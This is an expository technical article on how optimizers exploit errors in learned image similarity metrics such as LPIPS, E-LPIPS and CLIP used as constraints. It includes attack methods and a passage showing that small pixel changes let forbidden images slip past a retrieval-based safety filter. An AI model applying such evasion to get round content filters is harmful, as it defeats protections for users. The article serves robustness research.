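# Optimizing against learned similarity metrics used as safety constraints

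## What learned similarity metrics are and how they serve as constraints

A learned similarity metric is a function, built on a trained neural network, that scores how alike two items are, such as images, texts or recordings. The score is usually a distance, which is zero for identical items and larger the more they differ. Engineers first used these metrics to grade the output of image software (compression, sharpening, colorization), and now also use them as limits on other programs. An image editor may have to replace a photograph's background while staying close to the original. A content filter may have to reject anything too close to a known forbidden picture. Both cases involve an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for outputs with a high score on some objective. The limit holds only if the metric is accurate on the outputs the optimizer finds. Most of the research concerns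 images, where anyone can check the metric by looking at the two pictures.

### Why pixel distances fail

A simple way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them (the squared L2 distance, up to scale). If an image of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, alternating black (0) and white (1), is shifted one pixel to the right, every pixel flips and the mean squared difference is 1, the largest value possible. The mean squared difference between the original and a uniform grey image (0.5 everywhere) is only 0.25, so by this measure the grey image is more similar to the original than the shifted stripes are.

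Photographs are less extreme, but Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, still call the one-pixel shift the classic case of a change that leaves an image looking the same but sharply increases pixel distance. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of photographs and warned them that one of the two might have moved. For one-pixel shifts, 80.7% of the responses were "same", compared with 93.3% for identical pairs. Pixel distance can also understate a visible change. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that blurring an image is obvious to the eye but changes the L2 distance very little.

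The usual hand-designed alternative is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows. It still compares matching locations, so it also handles movement poorly.

### How LPIPS works

Zhang and colleagues proposed to compare images inside a neural network that had learned something else, namely to classify photographs. Their metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), takes these steps:

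1. Run both images through a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG and record the activations at several layers (five, for these two networks). At layer $l$ they form a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions, with a vector of channel values at each position.
2. Rescale the vector at every position to length one.
3. Subtract one image's vectors from the other's, and multiply each channel by a learned weight.
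4. Square the results and sum over channels, average over positions, and add up the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat{y}^l_{ij}$ and $\hat{y}^l_{0,ij}$ for the rescaled vectors of images $x$ and $x_0$ at position $(i,j)$, $w_l$ for the channel weights, and $\odot$ for channel-by-channel multiplication:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^l_{ij}-\hat{y}^l_{0,ij}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

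In the standard version, human judgments shape only the weights. The AlexNet version uses 1,152 weights, and training keeps them at zero or above so that a bigger difference in a channel can never reduce the measured distance between two images. About half end up at zero, so a change that appears only in those channels doesn't increase the distance. This is harmless when the metric is used to grade software, but it matters when an optimizer is searching for such changes.

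Zhang and colleagues collected the judgments with a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, in which a person sees a reference and two altered versions and picks the version that is more like the reference. Their dataset, BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), contains these judgments for image patches of 64 × 64 pixels. The alterations include noise, blur, warping and neural network artifacts, and a separate part of the dataset contains the outputs of real programs for tasks such as sharpening and colorization.

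People disagree on many of these triplets, so a metric that picks the version four of five judges prefer scores 0.8. The human benchmark is the probability that two randomly chosen people agree, which is $p^2+(1-p)^2$ when a fraction $p$ of people prefer one version. It averages 73.9% over the test sets. Pixel distance scored 63.2%, SSIM 63.1%, and LPIPS between 69.2% and 70.0%, depending on the classifier it was built on. LPIPS thus closed roughly three fifths of the gap between pixel distance and the human benchmark.

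This 2018 result was more encouraging than it looks, because ordinary classifiers scored 67% to 69% without any calibration. Zhang and colleagues concluded that perceptual similarity is "an emergent property shared across deep visual representations". If that is right, any good vision network provides a decent model of human perception with little extra work.

In the same paper, however, fitting the metric more closely to its training judgments made it slightly worse on other kinds of images. Training all of AlexNet, instead of just the channel weights, raised agreement with human judgments on familiar kinds of distortion from 78.7% to 80.6%, close to the human score of 82.6%. On the outputs of real programs, which the network had not trained on, agreement fell from 65.3% to 64.3%.

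LPIPS also did not fully solve the shift problem. Ghildyal and Liu shifted both altered versions in each BAPPS triplet by one pixel and counted how often a metric's ranking of the two flipped. On small patches, the ranking flipped in 12.3% of cases for pixel distance, 13.1% for SSIM and 6.8% for LPIPS. On patches of 256 × 256 pixels, the rates were nearly equal, at 3.6%, 3.2% and 2.8%. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reported results more favorable to LPIPS in a test of same-or-different judgments, where a two-pixel shift lowered the scores of two older measures by about 18 points and the LPIPS scores by between 3 and 7.

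### Embeddings, NIGHTS and DreamSim

LPIPS works on patches and textures. For whole images, engineers often turn to embeddings, the lists of numbers by which large networks represent an item. Two networks come up constantly in this literature. CLIP learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings; DINO learned from images alone. With $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, the cosine similarity of two images is

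$$s(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\langle \phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\rangle}{\|\phi(x_1)\|_2\,\|\phi(x_2)\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity, $s$, equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Some researchers use $1-s$ as the distance. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use $\sqrt{1-s}$, which satisfies the triangle inequality. They call it a pseudometric, meaning that two different images can be at distance zero. This must happen for some pairs, because a 224 × 224 color image holds 150,528 numbers, a typical CLIP embedding holds 512, and no continuous function can map the images to the embeddings without sending some different images to the same point.

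*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compared embeddings with human judgments on a new dataset, NIGHTS. The researchers generated 100,000 triplets with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each triplet came from a single prompt, so its images differ in pose, layout, color or number of objects. They then ran ten rounds of 2AFC judgments and kept only the 20,019 triplets on which everyone agreed. The pixel-based measure PSNR agreed with people on 57.1% of the test triplets, LPIPS on 70.7%, CLIP on 82% to 83% and the best version of DINO on 90.1%. The researchers built their own metric, also called DreamSim, by joining DINO and two versions of CLIP and adjusting under 1% of the parameters to the new judgments. It agreed with people on 96.2% of the test triplets.

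The 96.2% score covers only triplets with an obvious answer, because the four fifths on which people did not agree had dropped out. Fitting networks to NIGHTS also lowered their agreement with people on THINGS, a dataset about which kinds of object belong together.

"Similar" has no single meaning. A red circle is like a red square in color and like a blue circle in shape. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected a million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three images with respect to a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. LPIPS scored 46.2% and DreamSim 50.5%, since each gives the same answer whatever the aspect. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4%. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on their own data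 came within 2.8 points of the human figure, but the gap was 10 points in a 2AFC test on outputs of image programs it had never seen. *CLPIPS* (2026) refits LPIPS to human rankings because existing metrics still miss judgments that depend on the task or the user. An engineer who writes "stay close to the original" into a program has usually not decided which sense of similarity is meant, so the choice of metric determines it.

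### Three ways a metric enters an optimization

Let $r(x)$ be whatever the optimizer is after (how well an edit follows its instructions, say), $x_0$ the reference, and $d$ the metric. One option is a hard limit:

$$\max_x\; r(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le\varepsilon$$

Another is a penalty, where $\lambda$ sets the price of distance:

$$\max_x\; r(x)-\lambda\, d(x,x_0)$$

The penalty and the hard limit are closely related. Suppose $x^*$ is the best output under the penalty. Any output with a higher $r$ and no greater distance would have scored better under the penalty, so $x^*$ is also the best output under a hard limit of $\varepsilon=d(x^*,x_0)$. Therefore, if an optimizer can exploit an error in $d$ under the penalty, it can also exploit that error under some hard limit.

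The third option is to make similarity part of the reward on which a generator trains. With $\theta$ for the generator's parameters and $\beta$ for the weight on similarity, training solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x)+\beta\, s(x,x_0)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of the generator's outputs. If $s=1-d$, the bracket is just the penalty plus a constant. What changes is the thing being searched over. The optimizer now adjusts a model, and a model that has found a weakness in the metric can reuse it on every later input. Kettunen and colleagues describe training on a similarity metric as "a potential adversarial situation" for this reason: if the metric cannot tell like from unlike, training may drive the model to produce nonsense.

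### Missed differences and false differences

A metric can wrongly assign a small distance to things that people see as different (a *missed difference*) or a large distance to things that people see as the same (a *false difference*). Under pixel distance, the stripes were a false difference, and mild blur is a missed one.

Which error is dangerous depends on the direction of the constraint. A stay-close constraint, $d(x,x_0)\le\varepsilon$, fails when the metric misses a difference, because an output that is no longer similar to $x_0$ still gets a small distance and passes. False differences only make the constraint too strict, so it rejects some acceptable edits and the optimizer reaches a lower $r$.

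A stay-away constraint, $d(x,x_{\text{bad}})\ge\tau$, requires the output to be at least a distance $\tau$ from a forbidden item $x_{\text{bad}}$. It is vulnerable to false differences, where an attacker alters a forbidden picture so slightly that it looks the same, but the measured distance rises above $\tau$ and the copy passes. Croce and colleagues tested this attack on a filter that recognizes unsafe images by retrieving the known images closest to them. With CLIP or DreamSim as the metric, the filter was more than 90% accurate on unaltered images, but less than 40% accurate after an attacker changed each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

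Whether a metric is safe to use as a constraint depends on the constraint. A metric that catches every real difference but also reports many false ones would be annoying in an image editor, where it would reject edits that are close enough to the original, and useless in a content filter, where it would let through material that closely resembles banned content.

### Why agreement scores say little about optimized outputs

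The scores from BAPPS and NIGHTS are averages over pairs that researchers selected without regard to the metric's mistakes. A metric used as a constraint has to be accurate on the particular output the optimizer chooses, and that choice depends on the metric.

Suppose an editor has three candidates for altering a photograph, where a higher $r$ means a more dramatic result (the numbers are invented):

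| Candidate | What people see | $r$ | $d$ | $r-2d$ | $r-10d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the same scene, lightly edited | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| B | a different scene | 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −4.10 |
| C | a different scene (missed difference) | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The metric scores A and B correctly. A hard limit of $\varepsilon=0.15$ excludes B, and C beats A. Tightening the limit to $\varepsilon=0.09$ excludes A as well, leaving only C. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 also leaves C ahead of A. C has a better objective value and a smaller measured distance than A, so no setting of $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$ makes A win.

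How common would candidates like C have to be? Say they are one in a thousand, so that a random check of the metric finds it 99.9% accurate. An optimizer that draws 100 candidates and keeps the best permitted one has a 9.5% chance of having a C among them. With 1,000 draws the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. If missed differences had nothing to do with $r$, they would still win only one time in a thousand. But a stay-close constraint is there precisely because large changes pay, and a missed difference is a large change at a small price. (In 2026 researchers began to prove theorems about learned constraints of this general kind.)

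Such candidates exist among ordinary, unaltered photographs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a similarity below 0.6 under DINOv2, a successor to DINO that keeps more visual detail. The search found "CLIP-blind pairs", plainly different pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrains CLIP to distinguish such pairs better, but a new search against the retrained model might still find others. LPIPS also has difficulty with small but important details. The image pairs in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) differ in a detail that changes the answer to a question and that people reliably spot, yet they average 0.95 on CLIP similarity and only 0.14 on LPIPS distance.

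An optimizer that follows gradients can exploit a metric's flaws without relying on chance. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested 17 metrics on what should be the easiest possible task. They started from a damaged copy of an image and adjusted its pixels to minimize the metric's distance to the original. The score improved substantially every time, but with many of the metrics the final image looked worse than the damaged copy. Ding and colleagues attribute this to many-to-one mappings. A metric that discards information before comparing images cannot detect errors that the optimizer introduces in the discarded part.

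A metric's agreement with human judgments would not have predicted whether it failed this test. MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM, recovered the original image, while PieAPP, a learned metric, was among those that Ding and colleagues fault for discarding information. On BAPPS, however, Ghildyal and Liu measured slightly lower agreement for MS-SSIM (62.5%) than for PieAPP (64.2%). LPIPS did well enough for Ding and colleagues to keep it for further experiments, but this test only moves the image toward the original. A constraint is harder to maintain because optimizing $r$ moves the image away from the original, and Kettunen and colleagues had already broken LPIPS with that sort of search in 2019.

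The extreme case of selection is the adversarial perturbation, a change too small for people to care about that is designed to make the network make a mistake. It is usually computed from the network's own gradients. Croce and colleagues applied such changes to the reference images in NIGHTS, moving each color value by at most 4 steps out of 255. DINO's agreement with people fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and a CLIP model's fell from 85.1% to zero.

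## 2019: Images that LPIPS rates as close and people see as different

The year after LPIPS came out, Kettunen and colleagues used it as a constraint and optimized against it. They searched for image pairs that LPIPS rates as close but people see as different, and for pairs that LPIPS rates as far apart but people see as similar. LPIPS did badly on both. They then built a replacement, E-LPIPS (for "ensembled"), which was much more robust to the same attacks.

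### Attacks A1 and A2

For the attack they call A1, they took a photograph $a$ and an unrelated photograph $b$. The optimizer had to get as close to $b$ as it could in plain pixel distance while the metric $d$ still rated the result as close to $a$:

$$\min_x\; \|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

This is the hard limit from the previous section, with $r(x)=-\|x-b\|_2^2$. Kettunen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of $a$, which they call the anchor. So any image within this limit is, according to the metric, no more different from $a$ than the anchor is.

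An accurate metric would have let the optimizer do little more than shift $a$ slightly toward $b$, but with LPIPS it produced pictures that look very different from $a$. When LPIPS used the VGG network, the average result over 30 photographs was 16.2 times as far from $a$ in pixel distance as the anchor was. The ratio was 15.2 when LPIPS used SqueezeNet, a smaller network, and 3.0 under E-LPIPS.

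These figures need careful interpretation because they measure pixel distance. Even a perfect metric would allow values above 1 for harmless changes such as a one-pixel shift. Kettunen and colleagues report no test in which viewers rated the attack images. The evidence that people see them as different is the pictures themselves, printed in the paper beside the originals.

Attack A2 runs the other way. It looks for the largest metric distance within a small pixel budget $\delta$:

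$$\max_x\; d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-a\|_2^2\le\delta$$

The altered copy's distance from $a$ is naturally compared with the average distance between different photographs in the set. Under LPIPS with VGG, it was 3.12 times that average, even though the copy is a near-duplicate of $a$. The ratio was 1.74 with SqueezeNet and 0.63 with E-LPIPS.

A1 breaks stay-close constraints by producing missed differences, and A2 breaks stay-away constraints by producing false differences. For LPIPS, no choice of threshold would stop A2. A content filter's threshold $\tau$ has to be below the distance of a typical unrelated picture, or the filter would reject most innocent images, and A2 goes well past that distance. E-LPIPS leaves a little room for a useful threshold. With $\tau$ at 0.7 of the average distance, the filter would catch the average attack image, but it would also reject any innocent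 picture closer than that.

### Blind directions and the Hessian

Both failures have the same cause, which shows up when one looks at how the metric behaves for very small changes. Add a small change $v$ to an image $x_0$. The distance $d(x_0,x_0+v)$ is zero at $v=0$ and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero, and the leading term is quadratic:

$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx \tfrac12\, v^\top H v$$

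$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in image space (a particular pattern of pixel changes), and the matching eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the metric's sensitivity to that pattern. Moving a length $t$ along an eigenvector costs a distance of about $\lambda t^2/2$. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, an optimizer can therefore travel

$$t=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$$

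A direction with a tiny $\lambda$ is a blind spot, meaning that real changes along it barely move the metric. The ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, called the condition number, says how uneven the metric is. Kettunen and colleagues estimated these quantities around ten photographs, scaling each metric so that its average eigenvalue is 1:

| | LPIPS | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4,540 | 375 |
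| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.00000552 | 0.00855 |
| Condition number | 112,000,000 | 25,600 |
| Variance of the eigenvalues | 422 | 11.6 |

At a fixed measured distance, how far an image can move in a direction is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The square root of the condition number therefore gives how many times farther it can move in the least sensitive direction than in the most sensitive one. This ratio is $\sqrt{112{,}000{,}000}\approx 10{,}600$ for LPIPS and $\sqrt{25{,}600}=160$ for E-LPIPS.

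Dividing one row of this table by another won't give the condition numbers, because the rows come from images of different sizes. The smallest eigenvalues were too hard to compute at full size, so Kettunen and colleagues computed them and the condition numbers on images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the other rows on images of 400 × 400. For the small images, they also had to simplify E-LPIPS by removing one source of randomness and fixing the set of transformations at 256. Its results improved as they enlarged that set, so they expect the full metric to be more even than the table shows.

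The same numbers allow a rough comparison with attack A1. For noise spread evenly over all directions, the relevant eigenvalue is the average, which is 1 after scaling, so noise of length $\rho$ produces a distance of about $\rho^2/2$. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a change of length $\rho/\sqrt{\lambda}$ produces the same distance. In the least sensitive direction, that is about 426 times the length of the noise for LPIPS and 11 times for E-LPIPS. A1 achieved 16.2 and 3.0. It fell short of the maximum partly because it was moving toward a particular picture, and partly because the quadratic formula holds only near $a$ and pixel values are bounded. A2 uses the directions to which the metric is most sensitive. In the most sensitive direction, a change of the same length as the noise produces 4,540 times the noise's distance under LPIPS and 375 times under E-LPIPS.

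LPIPS also has many blind directions. Most of its eigenvalues are near zero, and a few very large ones raise the average. An optimizer therefore doesn't have to find one rare direction among the 480,000 in a 400 × 400 color image.

Optimization can also produce such images without an adversarial objective. Kettunen and colleagues computed a kind of average of ten noisy copies of the same photograph by finding the image with the smallest total squared distance to them. Under pixel distance, the noise cancels out, so the average is cleaner than any of the copies. The LPIPS average looked even less like the copies than the pixel average did, although the objective didn't reward moving away from them. The E-LPIPS average kept their noisy appearance.

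### Eigen-distortions, the precursor

This kind of analysis is older than LPIPS. In 2008 Wang and Simoncelli introduced maximum differentiation, a contest between two metrics that optimizes an image for one while holding the other's score fixed. A1 and A2 have much the same form, with pixel distance as the second metric. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) is a closer precedent for the Hessian analysis. It computed the changes that a model of vision predicts to be most and least noticeable, then showed them to people.

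They worked with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an observer could detect a small change from the model's noisy responses. If a model turns an image $x$ into responses $f(x)$ and adds uniform random noise to each response, the matrix is

$$J=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

This matrix is the Hessian, up to a factor of two, of a metric that squares the difference between two sets of responses, as LPIPS does. The smallest detectable amount of a distortion is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, the same square root as before. The matrix is far too big to store, but the calculation only needs its product with an image. Berardino and colleagues used power iteration, starting from white noise and repeatedly multiplying by the matrix and rescaling until the pattern settled on the most sensitive direction. Subtracting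 the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal and repeating the process gives the least sensitive direction. Kettunen and colleagues also used power iteration.

Viewers saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and said which looked more distorted. The experimenters varied the strength of the distortion to find the level at which viewers were right 75% of the time. If a model's ratings match human perception, that level should be much higher for the distortion it rates least noticeable than for the one it rates most noticeable.

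Three of the models were trained on human ratings of image quality. Their predictions correlated about equally well with held-out ratings: 0.86 for a generic convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a version of VGG16, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early visual processing. But in the distortion test, the 12-parameter model predicted human sensitivity far better than the other two, which did worse than even the early layers of a VGG16 that was never trained on ratings.

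The version of VGG16 in that test was close to LPIPS. It compared images by adding up squared differences over all the convolutional layers, with 13 weights fitted to human ratings. So there was already evidence in 2017 that a metric made by fitting weights on top of a classifier could match people's ratings well and still be insensitive to visible changes. Kettunen and colleagues added the long-range version, in which the optimizer has a goal that draws it far from the original image and only the metric constrains it.

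### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS changes LPIPS in four ways. The main one is to apply the same random transformation to both images before comparing them, and to define the distance as the average over all such transformations:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\right]$$

Each $T$ combines several operations with random settings. It may shift the image by up to seven pixels, flip it, swap its axes, permute its color channels, darken each channel by a different amount, or shrink the image by a factor of up to eight.

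E-LPIPS also changes the network. It compares activations at every convolutional layer, as well as the pixels themselves, which LPIPS leaves out. It replaces max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, with average pooling, because under max pooling an attacker can alter the smaller values without affecting later layers. It also uses dropout, which switches off a random 1% of the activations at each evaluation.

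Averaging helps for a simple reason. Write $M_T$ for the Hessian of the distance under one transformation. The Hessian of the average is the average of the $M_T$, so the sensitivity to a direction $u$ is

$$u^\top H u=\mathbb{E}_T\left[u^\top M_T\, u\right]$$

None of the terms on the right can be negative, so every transformation that exposes a change adds to the total. A direction is therefore blind for E-LPIPS only if it is blind under nearly all the transformations. Averaging also reduces the sensitivity of a direction that is extremely sensitive under one transformation but not the others. As the table shows, this narrows the spread of eigenvalues at both ends.

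To see which changes mattered, Kettunen and colleagues added them one group at a time and repeated attack A1 on the 30 photographs (the starting value differs slightly from the 16.2 of the main experiment):

| Metric under attack | Distance moved, relative to the anchor |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| + all layers, average pooling | 14.5 |
| + shifts, rotations and axis swaps | 10.8 |
| + color changes | 6.3 |
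| + several scales | 4.6 |
| + dropout | 3.0 |

Changing the layers and the pooling had little effect by itself, which is consistent with the all-layer VGG16's poor results in 2017. The color changes produced the largest drop. But each figure depends on which changes had already been made, so the table doesn't show how much any one change would contribute alone.

E-LPIPS agrees with people about as well as LPIPS does. It scored 69.16% on BAPPS, between the VGG version of LPIPS (68.65%) and the SqueezeNet version (70.07%). An engineer choosing among these three by score would have picked the SqueezeNet version, which A1 breaks about five times as badly as E-LPIPS. However, one evaluation of E-LPIPS takes about 10% longer than one of LPIPS, and a precise distance requires at least 300 evaluations. For training, one random transformation per step is usually enough because errors average out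 over many steps.

### Why it might work here when it fails for classifiers

This result looked odd in 2019 because random transformations had a poor record as a defense for image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random transformations at each step, a method known as expectation over transformation. Kettunen and colleagues used the same method against E-LPIPS, and the metric mostly withstood it.

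Their explanation is that an attacker only has to change one small output to fool a classifier, but has to change all the hidden features to fool a metric. They present this as a preliminary account and claim no theoretical guarantee. It fits A2, where the attacker does need to move many features, better than A1, where the attacker has to keep them all nearly still while the picture changes. LPIPS also already compares features from several layers across the whole image, yet A1 moved it 16 times the anchor distance. So a large number of features can't be enough to protect a metric, though it may still be what allows the averaging to work.

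The older paper *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) shows that it is easy to change thousands of features together, at least in one deep layer. The attacker changed each color value of a photograph by at most 10 steps out of 255 and made an entire deep layer of a classifier respond almost as it did to a different photograph. Often the altered image became the nearest neighbor of that other photograph among all images of its class. The layers near the input still responded much as they did to the original image, and controlling them took larger pixel changes. This gives some support to comparing every layer, since an attack on the deep layers may still be detectable in the shallow ones.

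A later classifier defense comes close to a direct test, because it also combines random transformations with features from many layers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) measured its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard suite of attacks, but fell to 11% and 14% under the paper's own attack. The defense had mostly been masking its gradients, which made them useless to an optimizer without removing the errors they would have led to.

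*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a bug in the first version of that attack let changes accumulate to as much as 160 steps out of 255, when the limit was 8. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. Fort, who co-designed the defense, got a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model, and added that people sometimes make the same mistakes as the classifier. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mistook an attacked picture of a house for a road, so even a pixel change within the usual limit can alter what people see.

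This doesn't refute Kettunen and colleagues, because the output of that defense is still a class label, but it raises the possibility that E-LPIPS also owes some of its strength to confusing the attacker. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) shows that this effect can be large. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a randomized classifier was 71% accurate under the usual averaged-gradient attack and 6% accurate under a better attack. The random transformations had made the gradient estimates noisy, and the better attack used a loss function and an optimizer that cope better with noise. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, with 34% accuracy under the usual attack and 30% under the better one.

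The 3.0 for E-LPIPS therefore comes from one attack, of a type that can badly underestimate how far an image can be moved. A stronger optimizer might well move it farther. The gain from dropout looks the most doubtful. Switching off 1% of the activations seems a small change to the metric, but it cut the distance the attack moved the image by a third. Some of that reduction could come from noisier gradients rather than from the metric missing fewer differences.

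Judging by the Hessian results, however, the improvement is probably real, at least close to the original image. For the smallest eigenvalues, Kettunen and colleagues used a version of E-LPIPS with no dropout and a fixed set of transformations, so randomness could not have hidden any weakness. The condition number was still more than 4,000 times lower than for LPIPS. It is unclear how much of the fivefold gain under A1 would survive a better attack. In an independent test, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) found E-LPIPS more robust than LPIPS with VGG to some attacks and less robust to others.

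### E-LPIPS as a training target

Kettunen and colleagues also trained networks to remove noise from photographs and to sharpen them, using each metric as the measure of error. E-LPIPS gave slightly better results. With some network designs, training on LPIPS occasionally got stuck on strange outputs, which never happened with E-LPIPS.

The gain was larger in *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024). Kang, Zhang and colleagues were training a fast image generator to copy the outputs of a slow one. To save computation, they built a version of LPIPS that compares images in the generator's compressed internal format, without converting them to pixels. This version agreed with human judgments about as well as the original, but training on it produced wavy, patchy artifacts. Even in a much simpler test, adjusting a single compressed image to match a known target, the optimizer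 never reached the target. With random transformations added, it recovered the target almost perfectly. The image restoration method in *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) still uses this ensembled version.

Training of this kind only pulls the output toward the reference, whereas A1 pulls it away, and the 3.0 shows that A1 could still do so to some extent despite the averaging. *R-LPIPS* (2023) instead trained the metric itself on adversarial examples.

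## 2020 to 2022: LPIPS as a limit on changes and as a training target

Researchers studying adversarial examples also needed to measure similarity, because an attack on a classifier is only interesting if the altered image still looks like the original. Most capped the pixel difference, but such a cap rules out even a slight rotation or change of tint. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) replaced the pixel cap with a limit on LPIPS. A year earlier, attack A1 had shown how far an optimizer can move an image within such a limit.

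### The neural perceptual threat model

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make. Ideally it would use the true perceptual distance $d^*(x_1,x_2)$, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as how different two images appear to humans. The attacker could then make any change with $d^*\le\varepsilon^*$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is the threshold below which people can't tell the two images apart. But nobody can compute $d^*$ without asking people, and an optimizer can't follow its gradient. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used LPIPS as a stand-in and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that grows as the classifier leans toward a wrong label, the attacker solves

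$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon$$

Their version of LPIPS omits the weights fitted to human judgments and takes the square root of the sum, so $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two vectors of activations, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(\tilde{x})$. A bound of 0.5 on this scale isn't comparable with standard LPIPS values.

The images within the bound form an "LPIPS ball", whose shape depends on a neural network and has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues search the ball in two ways.

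Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) takes small steps and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. The difficulty is choosing the step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $J$ the matrix of first derivatives of $\phi$, so that a small change $\delta$ costs a distance of about $\|J\delta\|_2$. The step that raises the loss most for a given cost is

$$\delta^*\;\propto\;(J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

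The matrix $J^\top J$ is half the Hessian of the squared distance. Inverting it divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the exact step is weighted toward the directions to which LPIPS is least sensitive. A good optimizer can therefore exploit these blind spots without being designed to find them, because moving in those directions adds the least LPIPS distance. PPGD only approximates this step, using five rounds of conjugate gradients. That probably weakens the effect, since five rounds are too few to resolve the smallest eigenvalues.

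The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),y)-\lambda\max\left(0,\;d(x,\tilde{x})-\varepsilon\right)$$

The penalty is zero up to a distance of $\varepsilon$ and grows by $\lambda$ for each unit beyond that. LPA starts with $\lambda=0.01$. If the resulting image is farther away than $\varepsilon$, LPA multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and runs the search again, for up to five runs. It then moves any image that is still too far away back to the $\varepsilon$ boundary.

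### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues then used these attacks to train classifiers, a method they call perceptual adversarial training (PAT). With $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, PAT solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y)\right]$$

The inner search is a faster version of LPA that does a single run and skips the final correction, so some training images end up outside the ball. The distance is computed with either a separate AlexNet or the classifier itself. When the classifier is used, the metric changes as the classifier learns.

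They tested the classifiers on five kinds of attack that PAT hadn't used: two with pixel caps ($L_\infty$, which limits the largest change to any color value, and $L_2$), one that alters the image's JPEG encoding, one that bends the image slightly, and one that shifts its colors. The third column below gives the share of images that each classifier got right under all five. The images come from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

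| Training | Unaltered images | All five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ cap | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ cap | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, classifier's own distance | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

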